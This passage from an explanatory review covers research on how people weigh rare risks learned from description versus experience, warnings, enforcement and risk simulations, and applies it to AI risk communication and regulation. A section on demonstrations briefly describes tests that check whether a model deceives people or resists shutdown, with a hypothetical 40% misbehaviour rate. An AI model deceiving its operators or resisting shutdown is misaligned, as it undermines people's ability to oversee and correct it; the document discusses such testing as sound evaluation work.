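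To estimate how much weight people gave to each probability, Cubitt and colleagues asked them to choose five times between each gamble and a sure sum. The sum rose when a person chose the gamble and fell when they chose the money, which narrowed down what the gamble was worth to them. The researchers then fitted a model related to prospect theory that separates the weight people give to a probability from the value they put on money. The median weights for a 5% chance of winning the £16 and for a 5% chance of winning nothing were as follows.

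| What people saw | Weight given to a 5% chance of winning | Weight given to a 5% chance of winning nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 12% | 37% |
| All 40 cards, with a record | 10% | 30% |
| All 40 cards, with a record, without knowing it was the whole deck | 7% | 26% |
| All 40 cards, without a record | 6% | 17% |
| 18 cards, with the rare colour under-represented | 4% | 0.3% |

In every group that saw the whole deck, the median weight given to these rare events was above the correct 5%. It was below 5% only among people whose samples contained too few of the rare cards. On this reading, people in earlier experiments underweighted rare events because they had not seen them, and this hid an underlying tendency to overweight them. The weights also fall from the top of the table to the bottom, which fits the view, favoured by several economists, that people overweight rare events after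 experience, but less than after description.

The individual figures are imprecise. For example, readers gave a higher median weight to a 90% chance of winning than to a 95% chance, which makes no sense as a considered preference. People who had seen the whole deck without a record gave less weight than readers to small chances of winning, and this was the clearest sign of a cause other than sampling error. They may have remembered the deck imperfectly, or they may have distrusted their memories and discounted the gamble. The researchers compared weights between groups more than 100 times, so some differences would look significant by chance, and they treat the result as a reason for further study.

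### Confidence in a small sample

People learn less from a sample than from a stated probability, even when the sample is perfectly representative, because they can't be sure that it is. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, argue that this difference explains part of the gap. In their example, a manager can keep an old product that returns $2 million or launch a new one that returns either $12 million or nothing, and one of five other firms that tried something similar succeeded.

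The old product is the better choice, on average, if the new one succeeds less than one time in six, because $2 million is a sixth of $12 million. If a report states that the success rate is 20%, the manager can be certain that the new product has the higher expected return. One success in five trials gives no such certainty. Suppose that the manager began by thinking every success rate equally plausible, as in Laplace's rule. The probability that the true rate is θ is then proportional to θ(1 − θ)^4, and the probability that θ is below one sixth is

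1 − (5/6)^6 − 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)^5 ≈ 0.26

The manager should therefore put a 26% chance on the old product being better. Ten successes in 50 trials would give the same observed rate but lower that chance to 22%. Klingebiel and Zhu call this number *statistical confidence*, and it depends only on the evidence, not on how sure a person feels.

Researchers compared three groups, using 214 students and 299 online workers in the United States. The first group drew samples. The second saw records of those samples without drawing any. The third read the same proportions as stated probabilities. Any difference between the first two groups must come from the experience of sampling, and any difference between the last two must come from having to infer the odds.

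Inference accounted for 33% of the gap and experience for the rest, but the share for experience is uncertain. The odds of choosing as if underweighting were 1.36 times as high among people who drew samples as among those who saw the records, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.95, so there may have been no difference. Klingebiel and Zhu left out cases in which people had made fewer than five draws or had not seen both outcomes of the gamble. The percentages therefore apply to the gap that remained after they had dealt with the most obvious effects of sampling error, not to the gap in the Haifa experiment.

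In both groups that relied on samples, people were more likely to choose as if underweighting when statistical confidence favoured that choice, and they responded to it more strongly than people with stated probabilities did. Some of these choices may still not have been the best available. With the same starting beliefs, the manager's estimate of the success rate after one success in five is two in seven, or 29%. The new product would then return $3.4 million on average, more than if its success rate were known to be 20%. A manager who keeps the old product because of the 26% chance is giving up expected profit out of caution about uncertain odds.

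### When the gap runs the other way

In 2016, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues reported that people sometimes overweight rare events more after experience than after description, which they called a "reversed" gap. They measured this by the curvature of a fitted weighting function, where 1 means no distortion of this kind and lower numbers mean more overweighting of rare events. According to Wulff and colleagues, the curvature in three new experiments was 0.73, 0.96 and 0.65 for people who read the odds, and 0.55, 0.55 and 0.42 for people who sampled.

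Most problems in those experiments had two risky options. When the same researchers analysed data from an earlier prediction competition in which one option was always safe, they got 0.59 for description and 0.91 for experience, which is the usual direction. The reversal and the original finding may therefore both be correct, for different kinds of problem.

One possible reason is that people who sample can never be sure that a safe option is safe. Someone who has drawn both 4 and 0 from one button may suspect that the button paying 3 every time also has a second outcome. That would make the gamble look better by comparison, so the person would seem to underweight the chance of getting 0. Klingebiel and Zhu describe this as overweighting an event that does not exist. People who read a description know that the 3 is certain. When both options are risky, neither group has a certain payment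 to compare with the gamble, and the difference disappears.

Fitted weights also depend on the formula researchers choose. A different team applied another formula to the same competition data and found outright underweighting after experience. Wulff and colleagues counted 32 published analyses of this type. Twelve found underweighting after experience and 14 found overweighting. Another three found overweighting that was weaker than after description, one found almost no distortion, and two were inconclusive.

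*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* still lists underweighting of rare events among the most robust findings about decisions from experience. That is a fair description of people's choices, at least when one option is safe. Researchers agree less about how much weight people give to events they have actually seen.

### Why the cause matters for warnings about AI

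If people neglect rare dangers mainly because they have not seen them, accurate statistics should correct most of the error. Cubitt and colleagues note that the gap would then be a reason to attend to what information people have, but would not fundamentally challenge theories of preference. A public register of AI failures, modeled on the doctors' vaccine registry, could supply such statistics.

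Statistics would help less if people discount events that they have seen or already know about. The students in Barron and Yechiam's experiment expected large losses more often than they occurred, so they did not need to be told that such losses happened. They would have needed a reminder of the losses when they chose. The Nottingham results are weak evidence that a visible record could provide one. If Klingebiel and Zhu are right that people also react to the uncertainty of small samples, a register would change decisions more as it grew, even if the rate of failures in it stayed the same.

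A register cannot include statistics on a catastrophe that has never happened. Officials could publish only estimates and the arguments for them, and people would have to decide how much to trust both.

Most people have at least heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, whereas the students who pressed unmarked buttons did not know that a loss of 32 was possible unless they drew it. According to Klingebiel and Zhu, experiments in which people knew the possible outcomes before sampling found little underweighting of rare events, and sometimes overweighting. Klingebiel and Zhu also told their participants the possible outcomes and still found a gap, so knowing what could happen may reduce the neglect of rare events without removing it.

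### Limits of the experiments

The stakes were very small. The largest loss in Haifa was worth 64 US cents, and every student received $4.50 for taking part. People at Nottingham earned £11.50 on average. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap was about the same whether or not people's pay depended on their choices, but that comparison is weak evidence about decisions that could kill people. The Basel students tripled their draws when the pay rose tenfold, which suggests that people facing serious consequences would gather more information where they could.

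Most participants in the early experiments were students. Klingebiel and Zhu found that online workers, whose average age was 37, behaved much like the students they tested, so the gap is not limited to students. Neither group resembles ministers or regulators, who have advisers and must justify their decisions to others.

The least likely outcome in the Haifa and Nottingham experiments had a probability of 2.5%, or one in 40. Within the range researchers tested, the gap grew as events became rarer, but nobody can safely extend that trend to a danger with a probability of one in 10,000.

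To keep the experiments comparable, Wulff and colleagues also included only those in which the odds stayed fixed, each person decided without regard to other players, and nobody knew anything about the odds before sampling. With AI, new systems change the risks, companies and governments react to one another, and most people had read warnings or reassurances before they first used a chatbot.

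## Experiments on warnings, safe experience and feedback

The students in Haifa had either the odds or the outcomes. Most people thinking about AI have some of both, because they have heard warnings of a catastrophe and have used AI products that never caused one. Experiments that combine warnings with experience suggest that the order matters, and that a run of ordinary outcomes can weaken even a warning that people can still see.

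### The same warning before and after a safe start

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, asked students to choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but each press carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some students, picked at random, read a warning with these odds before their first choice. The rest read it after 50 choices, with an added line saying the danger had been there from the beginning. The researchers compared the last 50 choices, when both groups had read the warning.

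In theory the order should make no difference. If p is the chance of the loss, Bayes' rule gives

P(p | warning and safe run) ∝ P(p) × P(warning | p) × P(safe run | p)

and the product is the same whichever piece of evidence comes first. The safe run was also almost worthless as evidence. A button with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss will produce 50 safe presses in a row 95% of the time, so a student who believed the warning had nothing to learn from them.

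The timing of the warning made a large difference. When the screen showed what both buttons had paid in each round, students who got the early warning chose the risky button in 53% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 80% for students who got the late warning. Barron and colleagues had to exclude the few people who saw the $15 loss. Because this could have distorted the comparison, they ran another version that held back any loss until the end of the session, and the figures were 46% and 71%. In the first version, students saw only what the button they chose had paid, and the difference was in the same direction but more likely to be due to chance.

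Part of the explanation is habit. Students who had not yet read the warning mostly pressed the risky button, and people tend to repeat what they have been doing. Barron and colleagues estimated that habit accounted for about four fifths of the difference immediately after the late warning but almost none of it by the last round. Over the whole second half, 70% to 90% of the difference came from a lasting change in people's willingness to take the risk. They also considered whether students who were used to 13 cents had come to see 10 cents as a loss and gambled to avoid it. Standard versions of prospect theory produced such an effect, but it was several times too small to explain the difference.

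An early warning had no detectable advantage when people only watched at first. In a fourth experiment, 60 students spent the first 50 rounds pressing a button that displayed outcomes from both options, with no choice to make and no money at stake. Students who read the warning before watching then chose the risky button 77% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate among those who read it after watching. Barron and colleagues concluded that a warning has to coincide with the start of people's decisions.

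It is harder to say which group chose better. The risky button paid about 11.5 cents a press on average, so the late warning left people with the more profitable habit. But when 50 other students read a full description of both buttons and chose in advance for 100 rounds, they picked the risky one only about a quarter of the time. By that standard, the early warning kept people closer to what they would have wanted with all the facts, though they still took more risk than people who had never seen the 13 cents come up.

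Some drug warnings have had similar effects. After American regulators put their strongest warning on cisapride, a stomach medicine, in 1995, its use fell by 17% among first-time patients and rose by 2% among repeat patients. People who have owned a car for more than two years are also less likely to respond to a safety recall. As Barron and colleagues acknowledge, these groups were self-selected. Patients who stay on a drug may be the ones who need it most or tolerate it best, and their own safe record may be real evidence about their risk. This explanation does not apply to the laboratory students, who all faced the same odds.

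Applying this to AI means extrapolating from a $15 loss with known odds to a catastrophe with no agreed odds. If the result carries over, a warning about a new type of system should have the most effect when people or governments first decide whether to use it, and less after a year without trouble. But in the experiment where students only watched, the early warning gained nothing, and many people's experience with AI resembles that sequence. They heard that AI might be dangerous long before they had any decision to make about it, and have since watched a long run of mostly harmless products. A new product that requires a new decision might restore some of the early warning's advantage, but nobody has tested whether people treat such a product as new or as more of what they already know.

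### Odds on the screen, outcomes in the memory

When a warning comes late, people weigh it against experience they already have. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, studied the opposite order, giving the description first and adding experience afterwards. They gave 125 Israeli students 30 problems, repeating each one 25 times. Almost all the problems stated the full odds, and students could see them throughout. The students saw no results for the first five rounds. From the sixth round on, after each choice, they saw what both options had paid. Where the full odds were stated, these results gave the students no new information about them, but their choices still changed.

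| Safe option | Risky option | Chose the risky option before feedback | Chose it with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 | 5% chance of losing 20 | 49% | 63% |
| Win 1 | 5% chance of winning 20 | 39% | 33% |
| Win 2 | 1% chance of winning 101, otherwise win 1 | 55% | 43% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 42% | 60% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 49% | 40% |

All five changes are in the direction expected if the rare outcome lost influence. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* presents the first row as a reversal, from tending to accept the sure loss to preferring the gamble. That reading is generous, because the group initially split 51 to 49. Before feedback, only the long shot at 101 attracted a majority who seemed to overweight the rare event, and that majority was too small to rule out chance. The experiment is good evidence that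 feedback pushes people towards neglecting rare events, but weaker evidence that they initially overweight them, at least when the probability is 1% or more.

Erev and colleagues explain the change partly by regret. In 95% of rounds, a student who accepted the sure loss of 1 learned that the gamble would have lost nothing. The students seem to have tried to avoid this regret by choosing the option that usually turned out better over the one that was better on average. The researchers also posted a model that combines the average payoff with small samples of possible outcomes, and challenged others to predict choices in a new set of problems more accurately. The 12 best of the 25 entries were all variants of the posted model.

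Erev and Marx, in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, give evidence that feedback does more than help people understand the descriptions. In one problem, the first option had a 50% chance of paying 9 and the second a 50% chance of paying 6, and whenever one paid, the other did not. Better understanding should have made people choose the first option more often, since it is plainly better, but feedback made them choose it less often. Half the time, they saw the second option pay 6 while the first paid nothing.

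The effect has a limit. Another problem offered a choice between a sure 19 and a gamble that paid 20 nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 20. The gamble was worth only 16 on average. Feedback made the students less sensitive to the rare loss, but they still preferred the sure payment. When the safe option is better by a wide enough margin, people can accept getting slightly less in most rounds.

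These experiments give mixed evidence on whether a reminder at the moment of choice would keep people from discounting a danger they know about. In the Nottingham experiment, people who could consult a record of the cards gave rare outcomes somewhat more weight, which weakly supports the idea. Erev's students saw the odds at every decision, but their choices still drifted away from them. By extrapolation, a permanent notice on an AI product about the chance of a serious failure would lose much of its force within a few uneventful uses. A record of actual failures might stay effective longer than a stated percentage because it would give people outcomes to recall, but these experiments did not compare the two.

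### Reactions in the rounds after a rare loss

Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, found the wavy pattern mentioned earlier in published data. After a rare event, sensitivity to it dipped at first and peaked 12 to 15 rounds later. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* reports a later replication in which people chose between nothing and a gamble that usually paid 1 but lost 10 one time in ten. They were most likely to gamble three rounds after a loss.

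Plonsky and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for patterns. Suppose a button has paid the sequence −1, −1, −1, +2 three times, and has then paid −1 three more times. Its average so far is −0.4, but most people would want to press it next. They rely on the three earlier runs of −1, −1, −1, each followed by +2, and ignore everything else they have seen. This strategy works very well when outcomes follow a sequence.

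When outcomes are random, the same habit makes people underweight a loss that has just happened. Erev gives the example of someone who faces the gamble with the loss of 10 and judges similarity by the last three outcomes. By round 64, that person has about 44 similar occasions to draw on if none of the last three outcomes was a loss, but fewer than five if one was, because losses are rare. A set that small often includes no other loss, so the gamble has about a 59% chance of looking profitable, compared with just under 50% for the larger set. The real data were even wavier than this rule predicts, so Plonsky and colleagues also assumed that people sometimes follow trends.

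In the replication, people who had just gambled and lost were more likely to switch to the safe option in the next round than people who had gambled and won (33% against 22%). But people who had played safe were more likely to try the gamble next after seeing it lose (58%) than after seeing it win (48%). *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* treats both results as examples of a general tendency for people to change their choice after a surprise. Only about 25 people faced each problem, so the percentages are rough. *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience*, which draws on three million choices from 139 studies, notes that earlier research had reported people both repeating and avoiding a choice after a rare win.

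If something similar happens with AI, some decision-makers could feel soon after an incident that another is unlikely, and their caution might peak later. Nobody can convert "12 to 15 rounds" into weeks or months, because a round in these experiments is a choice followed by its result. A hospital using a diagnostic system might go through hundreds of rounds a day, and a legislature one in several years. The pattern also depends on a long series of comparable outcomes, so it applies more to operators who handle recurrent failures than to a public reacting to a single famous one. Operators who want to know whether an incident has made staff more careful may need to measure staff caution several times, since one measurement soon afterwards could mislead in either direction.

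### What people can see besides their own results

In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, Plonsky and Erev (2017) found the wave after rare losses when people saw the payoffs of both options, but not when they saw only the outcome of their own choice. They attribute the difference partly to the hot-stove effect, in which people avoid an option after a loss.

People also learn faster when they see forgone payoffs. In an experiment by Ernan Haruvy and Ido Erev that Barron and colleagues cite, people chose between a button that always paid 10 points and one that always paid 11. The typical person picked the better button 81% of the time over the first 100 rounds, and 93% when the screen also showed what the other button would have paid.

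But when the danger is rare, seeing both payoffs corrects any excessive fear of the risky option and also gives people repeated reasons to stop being careful. In Barron's experiment, students who heeded the early warning saw in round after round that caution had cost them 3 cents, and almost none saw it save them $15. By the second half, they were choosing the risky button about half the time. The timing of the warning still mattered when students saw both payoffs. Both groups had seen the same outcomes, so the early warning's advantage cannot have come from keeping people away from the risky button's good results.

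An AI developer that delays a release for extra testing may be in a similar position, though this is again an extrapolation. It can see the customers and revenue that a less careful competitor gains, but it will learn of the competitor's failures only if someone publishes them. The forgone payoffs it sees are therefore better than the true ones, since they include most of the gains and leave out many of the losses. Compulsory incident reporting would correct this by making the losses visible. It could do little about a danger so rare that there is nothing to report, because even an accurate record would consist almost entirely of cases in which the less careful choice did better.

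There is less evidence on how people learn from other people's outcomes. Hertwig and Wulff list as an open question how far vicarious experience, such as watching someone else get hurt, works like one's own, though they mention research suggesting that the two involve similar neural processes. Barron's watching experiment had no other person to watch, so it shows only that outcomes without choices or stakes can still influence what people do later. In computer simulations, seeing others' results strengthened the effect of penalties when the authorities caught enough offenders. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from news about strangers, which falls somewhere between description and experience, so it is uncertain which of the two sets of results should apply.

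### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

If people neglect rare losses, one remedy is to make smaller losses more frequent. Experiments on one-off choices seem to support the opposite approach. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people a sure loss of 5 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, about four in five took the sure loss. This suggests that an enormous fine for one offender in a thousand would deter people better than a small fine for every offender. Erev argues that this no longer holds once people have broken the rule a few times without being punished.

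Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, give the example of workplace ear protection, which workers often go without because the discomfort is immediate and the hearing damage comes later. They also set out a simple model of rule enforcement. Suppose N people could each save an amount C by breaking a rule, the fine F is larger than C, and the authorities can punish at most M people at a time. If everyone breaks the rule, each person's expected fine is F × M/N. When that is less than C, universal violation sustains itself. Universal obedience does too, because a lone violator would certainly pay F to save C. The authorities can prevent universal violation by announcing that they will punish the first M violators. Nobody then wants to be among the first, so a fine only slightly larger than C is enough.

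Real people don't know all this and learn partly by breaking the rule and seeing what happens, so the researchers simulated four agents who learned from small samples of their own past outcomes. Breaking the rule saved 2 points and the fine was 3. When the authorities had one punishment per round, given to a randomly chosen violator, the agents broke the rule 79% of the time. When the authorities could instead use the same total of 200 punishments on the first 200 violations, the rate was 10%. The agents learned early to follow the rule, and the authorities never ran out of punishments.

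The simulations also separated how often the authorities detect a violation from how much they charge for it. Under the policy of punishing early violations, the researchers kept the chance of detection multiplied by the fine at 3 points:

| Chance of detecting a violation | Fine | Share of choices that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 54% |
| 30% | 10 | 29% |
| 70% | 4.3 | 16% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 11% |

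Frequent detection did not reduce violations by itself. When the authorities had one punishment per round to spread over everybody, violations rose from 60% at the lowest detection rate to 80% at the highest. Inspectors who detect nearly all violations but can punish only a fraction of them may prevent fewer violations than inspectors who detect few but impose a heavy fine for each.

Experiments with people support the main prediction. *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 816 students and online workers had repeated chances to gain by breaking rules. Frequent inspections with low fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with high fines, even though the expected penalty was the same.

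In a field study of college exams by Erev, Ingram and colleagues, some proctors delayed drawing the seating map that universities use to prove cheating and justify harsh punishment. Instead, they moved any student who seemed to be looking around to the front row, which took up about a minute of the student's time. Erev and Marx report that this reduced cheating. The test is realistic, but students in the front row also have fewer papers to look at, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction.

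Erev and Marx find the same contrast in the COVID-19 pandemic. Lotteries that gave vaccinated people a small chance of a large prize did little to raise vaccination rates. Rules that made unvaccinated people take time-consuming tests before entering public places appear to have worked better. The two policies differed in many other ways, though; for example, one offered a reward and the other imposed a nuisance. The best-known attempt to punish every visible offence, in New York in the 1990s, coincided with a large fall in crime, but researchers still dispute whether the policy caused it.

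If the same holds for AI, regulators would change more behaviour with frequent inspections and prompt, modest penalties than with the threat of a ruinous fine after a disaster. Regulators could charge a developer a fixed sum each time it skipped a required test or reported an incident late. They should penalise late or missing reports, not the incidents themselves, because otherwise reporting an incident would bring a fine. A developer would face these small penalties often enough to learn from them, but might never experience the large fine, or only after the harm was done.

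Two features of the industry could defeat this approach. First, large companies employ lawyers who can work out expected fines from the text of a law, so they may respond to a rare severe penalty more like people who have read the odds than like students who learn them by pressing buttons. Second, a gentle fine works only if it exceeds what the offender gains. The student in the exam loses a minute and gains perhaps a few marks. If skipping a safety test lets a developer release a model a month before its competitors, the fine would have to exceed the value of that month's lead, and a regulator would find it hard to impose penalties of that size quickly and often.

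## Simulated experience and demonstrations of risk

Pilots practise emergencies in flight simulators, and researchers have tried something similar with risks that people usually know only from statistics. In *simulated experience*, people learn the odds of a risk by drawing outcomes from a model of it, without suffering those outcomes. The students in Haifa did this whenever they tried a button for free. If the method works for financial and medical risks, it might also help people learn about an AI disaster before one happens.

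### Investors who drew their own returns

*The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways of explaining a risky investment: numbers, random draws from its possible returns, graphs, and a "risk tool" that combined these. According to *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2016), people in this and similar studies who drew returns understood the odds better, took more risk and did not regret it afterwards. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger then tested whether the effect lasts.

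The main experiment had 551 participants in Germany, who divided a sum between a deposit paying 1.8% a year and a fund that returned 7% a year on average but could lose money. Everyone read the fund's expected return and how widely its returns varied. One group also saw a bar chart of the possible results after seven years. A second group clicked to draw at least 15 random seven-year results and saw 50 in all. A third group saw such draws along with the fund's ups and downs during the seven years.

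| How people learned the odds | Share first put in the fund | Average estimate of the chance of a loss (true value 17.2%) | Average size of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and a bar chart | 43.8% | 31.4% | 21.6 |
| Drawing final results | 51.6% | 30.2% | 18.4 |
| Drawing results with their paths | 49.8% | 27.8% | 15.0 |

Drawing final results lowered the average estimated probability of a loss by only about one percentage point, yet it raised the share invested by nearly eight. Individual estimates became somewhat more accurate, so some people learned something, but the small change in the average estimate can hardly explain the increase in investment. As with Barron and Yechiam's students, changes in judged probability did not match changes in choice. The effects were also smaller than in earlier studies, and Bradbury and colleagues point out that those studies did not give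 the description group an easy-to-read bar chart. Part of the advantage those studies credited to simulation probably arose because they compared it with poor descriptions.

Participants then made 14 decisions, usually one a day, each covering half a year of the investment. Among the 384 who finished, the description group began with 44.9% in the fund and had 52.1% there by the seventh decision. Those who had drawn final results went from 52.7% to 54.8% over the same period. Bradbury and colleagues conclude that a simulation works as a "substitute" for actual investment experience, since the description group took several rounds of real results to reach a similar level of risk. The simulation did not change how people reacted to gains and losses, or how much they traded. The team published a later version as *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (2019).

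Investors who skip the simulation can still learn the risks by investing. A simulation of a catastrophe would be more valuable, if someone could build an accurate one, because nobody can learn those risks through experience in the same way.

### The luck of the draw

Abel, Cole and Zia (2021), in *Changing Gambling Behavior through Experiential Learning*, tried to teach people in South Africa how unlikely they were to win the national lottery. The 841 participants were mostly women and had about six years of schooling on average. Surveyors asked half of the participants to roll a die until it showed a six, then to roll two dice until both showed sixes. The surveyors then explained that winning the jackpot was less likely than rolling nine sixes with nine dice, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. The other half had a lesson about credit.

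On average, the game had no effect on gambling. People who rolled two sixes quickly played 29% more rounds of a small lottery offered straight afterwards than the control group, and people who took longer played 19% fewer. A year later, the lucky rollers were 45% more likely than the control group to have played the national lottery recently, and the unlucky ones were 34% less likely. The national lottery percentages exaggerate the effect because only 7.4% of the control group had played. Each group's difference from the control group was statistically significant only when the researchers combined all their measures. The difference between lucky and unlucky rollers is more reliable.

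Everyone who played the game heard the same odds, but they were still influenced by how long it took them to roll two sixes, which carries no information about the lottery. The game also accidentally misrepresented the odds. Surveyors were supposed to stop people after 25 failed attempts, but some stopped them sooner. The recorded median was 12 rolls, whereas fair dice would give about 25. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made multiple sixes seem easier to roll than they are.

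People using a simulator of AI accidents could have the same problem. The few who happened to see a disaster early might come away alarmed and the rest reassured, even though they had all read the same explanation.

### Patients and doctors who watched harms build up

Luck matters less if everybody sees a representative set of outcomes. Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks*, showed representative outcomes to 300 German patients who had taken strong opioids for at least three months for chronic pain not caused by cancer. Half saw a fact box, a table of how many patients in 100 benefit or are harmed. The other half watched an animation in which the same benefits and harms emerged over time.

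Before the trial, 91.4% of the patients thought the drugs' benefits outweighed their harms. Afterwards, 52.0% of the fact-box group and 44.7% of the simulation group still did. The fact-box group learned the numbers slightly better. About half of each group said they wanted to change their use of the drugs. Nine months later, 41.5% of the simulation group said they had cut down and 15.3% said they had stopped, compared with 34.1% and 7.3% of the fact-box group.

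A pair of trials with doctors had similar results. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) compared the same two formats, a fact box and a simulation, among 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists. At the start, these doctors were prescribing strong opioids to roughly a quarter of their chronic pain patients. They learned the numbers about equally well from either format. After nine months, the doctors who had seen the simulation reported prescribing strong opioids to about two fewer patients in every 100 than those who had seen the fact box.

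All this behaviour is self-reported, and about a fifth of the patients and nearly 30% of the doctors did not complete the follow-up. Every group received information in one of two formats, so the trials cannot show how much either format achieved by itself. The animation may also have worked for a reason other than its resemblance to experience. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that it showed patients that the benefits come first and the serious harms later, which the fact box did not convey. Only 15 of the 150 patients in the simulation group used its optional features, so most only watched.

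### Why an accurate simulation can reassure people

The investors became bolder and the patients more careful, most likely because they started with different beliefs. The investors had overestimated the chance of a loss, whereas the patients had underestimated the harms of their drugs. A simulation that represents a risk accurately should move people's estimates closer to the true odds, whether they started too high or too low. Anyone who hopes to use one to make the public more worried about AI therefore needs to know what the public already believes.

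When a harm is rare, most people who use an accurate simulation will never see it occur. At the odds in Barron's warning experiment, 1 in 1,000, a run of 50 draws will usually be safe. Someone who had feared a 10% chance would be right to lower that estimate a great deal after such a run, since a 10% risk would produce 50 safe draws in a row only 0.5% of the time. But the safe draws, like the quiet years at Vesuvius, are not enough to tell a very small risk from no risk at all. If the disaster is large enough, that difference determines whether a precaution is worth taking.

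A designer can make sure that everyone sees the disaster, but each method has a drawback. Showing 1,000 outcomes at once, with one marked, is close to giving people a statistic again. Adding extra disasters to the draws makes disasters seem more common than they are. The designer could explain the adjustment, but that might not be enough, because the choices of Erev's students drifted away from the odds even when the odds were on the screen.

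The designer of a simulated AI catastrophe also has to choose the odds. Hertwig and Wulff write that what people learn from experience is often "immediately authoritative" for them. That is useful if the simulation's model is good, but if the odds are a guess, users will absorb the designer's opinion while feeling that they learned it for themselves.

### What a demonstration adds

A demonstration shows people that something can happen but, unlike sampling, doesn't teach them how often it does. A crash test shows what happens to a car that hits a wall at a certain speed, but not how often drivers hit walls. AI companies and outside evaluators run similar tests when they put a model in an invented situation and check whether it deceives people or resists being shut down.

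To get from such a test to a risk in ordinary use, one needs a second number:

chance of harm per use = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model misbehaves in it

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 of 100 test runs, and a comparable situation arises once in 10 million conversations. The chance of harm in any one conversation is 4 in 100 million. An individual user could reasonably ignore that risk, but a company handling a billion conversations a day would have about 40 cases daily. The test alone can't support either conclusion because it provides only the 40% rate.

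The public often does not know how many scenarios testers tried. If testers try 1,000 scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance of a startling result, they have a 63% chance of getting at least one. An audience that sees only that result cannot tell whether the behaviour is rare or happens every time. Publishing the number of attempts would let the audience treat the demonstration as a sample of the system's behaviour, at least under test.

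People may infer how often something happens from a demonstration that gives no information about frequency. Hertwig and Wulff cite evidence that people become more confident in an assertion when it is repeated, whether or not it is true. A single recording of a misbehaving model, replayed for weeks, could therefore have some of the same effect as many incidents.

Still, people sometimes dispute whether a risk is possible at all. If someone believes that an AI system could never deceive its operators, one well-documented case is enough to refute them, and further statistics would add little. A demonstration is much less useful to someone who accepts that deception is possible but thinks it will be rare or easy to catch.

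### Arguments and stories about AI risk

Most experiments on how people respond to warnings about advanced AI have used arguments or articles. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's beliefs before and after the event.

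About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. In each survey, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
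|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, because people should be moved most by arguments they haven't heard before. But the groups are small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. The answer categories were also wide. A move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counts as 20 points, so nine newcomers each moving up one such category would produce the newcomers' whole average rise of 12 points.

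The audience was also unusual, because it had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its average estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption of unimpeded development, gave a median of 5%. There was no control group that answered twice without hearing the talk, and nobody asked the audience again weeks later. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares discuss both the self-selection and the social pressure. The result is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can raise concern among interested newcomers, but poor evidence of how it would affect anyone else.

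Argument and sampling could move the same audience's estimates in opposite directions. If the audience members had instead drawn from a simulator set to the researchers' median, they would have seen a catastrophe about once in every 20 draws. If they trusted the simulator, most of them would have had reason to lower their estimates.

Experts seem harder to persuade by argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read articles on AI safety. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to establish that the articles had any effect. The experts generally received the articles favourably, so readers may approve of an argument without changing their view of the risk.

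A story can make a risk feel personal without giving any evidence of its odds. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. They tested it in two policy areas, science funding and satellite cybersecurity.

Co-writing a story made the risk feel closer than reading a short general scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two areas. Attitudes to policy changed less consistently. Compared with reading the scenario, co-writing shifted them by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, and the effect on science funding was not statistically significant when co-writing was compared with unrelated writing.

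Neither topic was AI risk, so applying the result to AI is an extrapolation. But the result suggests that making a danger feel close will not reliably produce support for addressing it. A well-written story could also make a negligible risk feel as close as a serious one, because the story's effect does not depend on how likely the events are.

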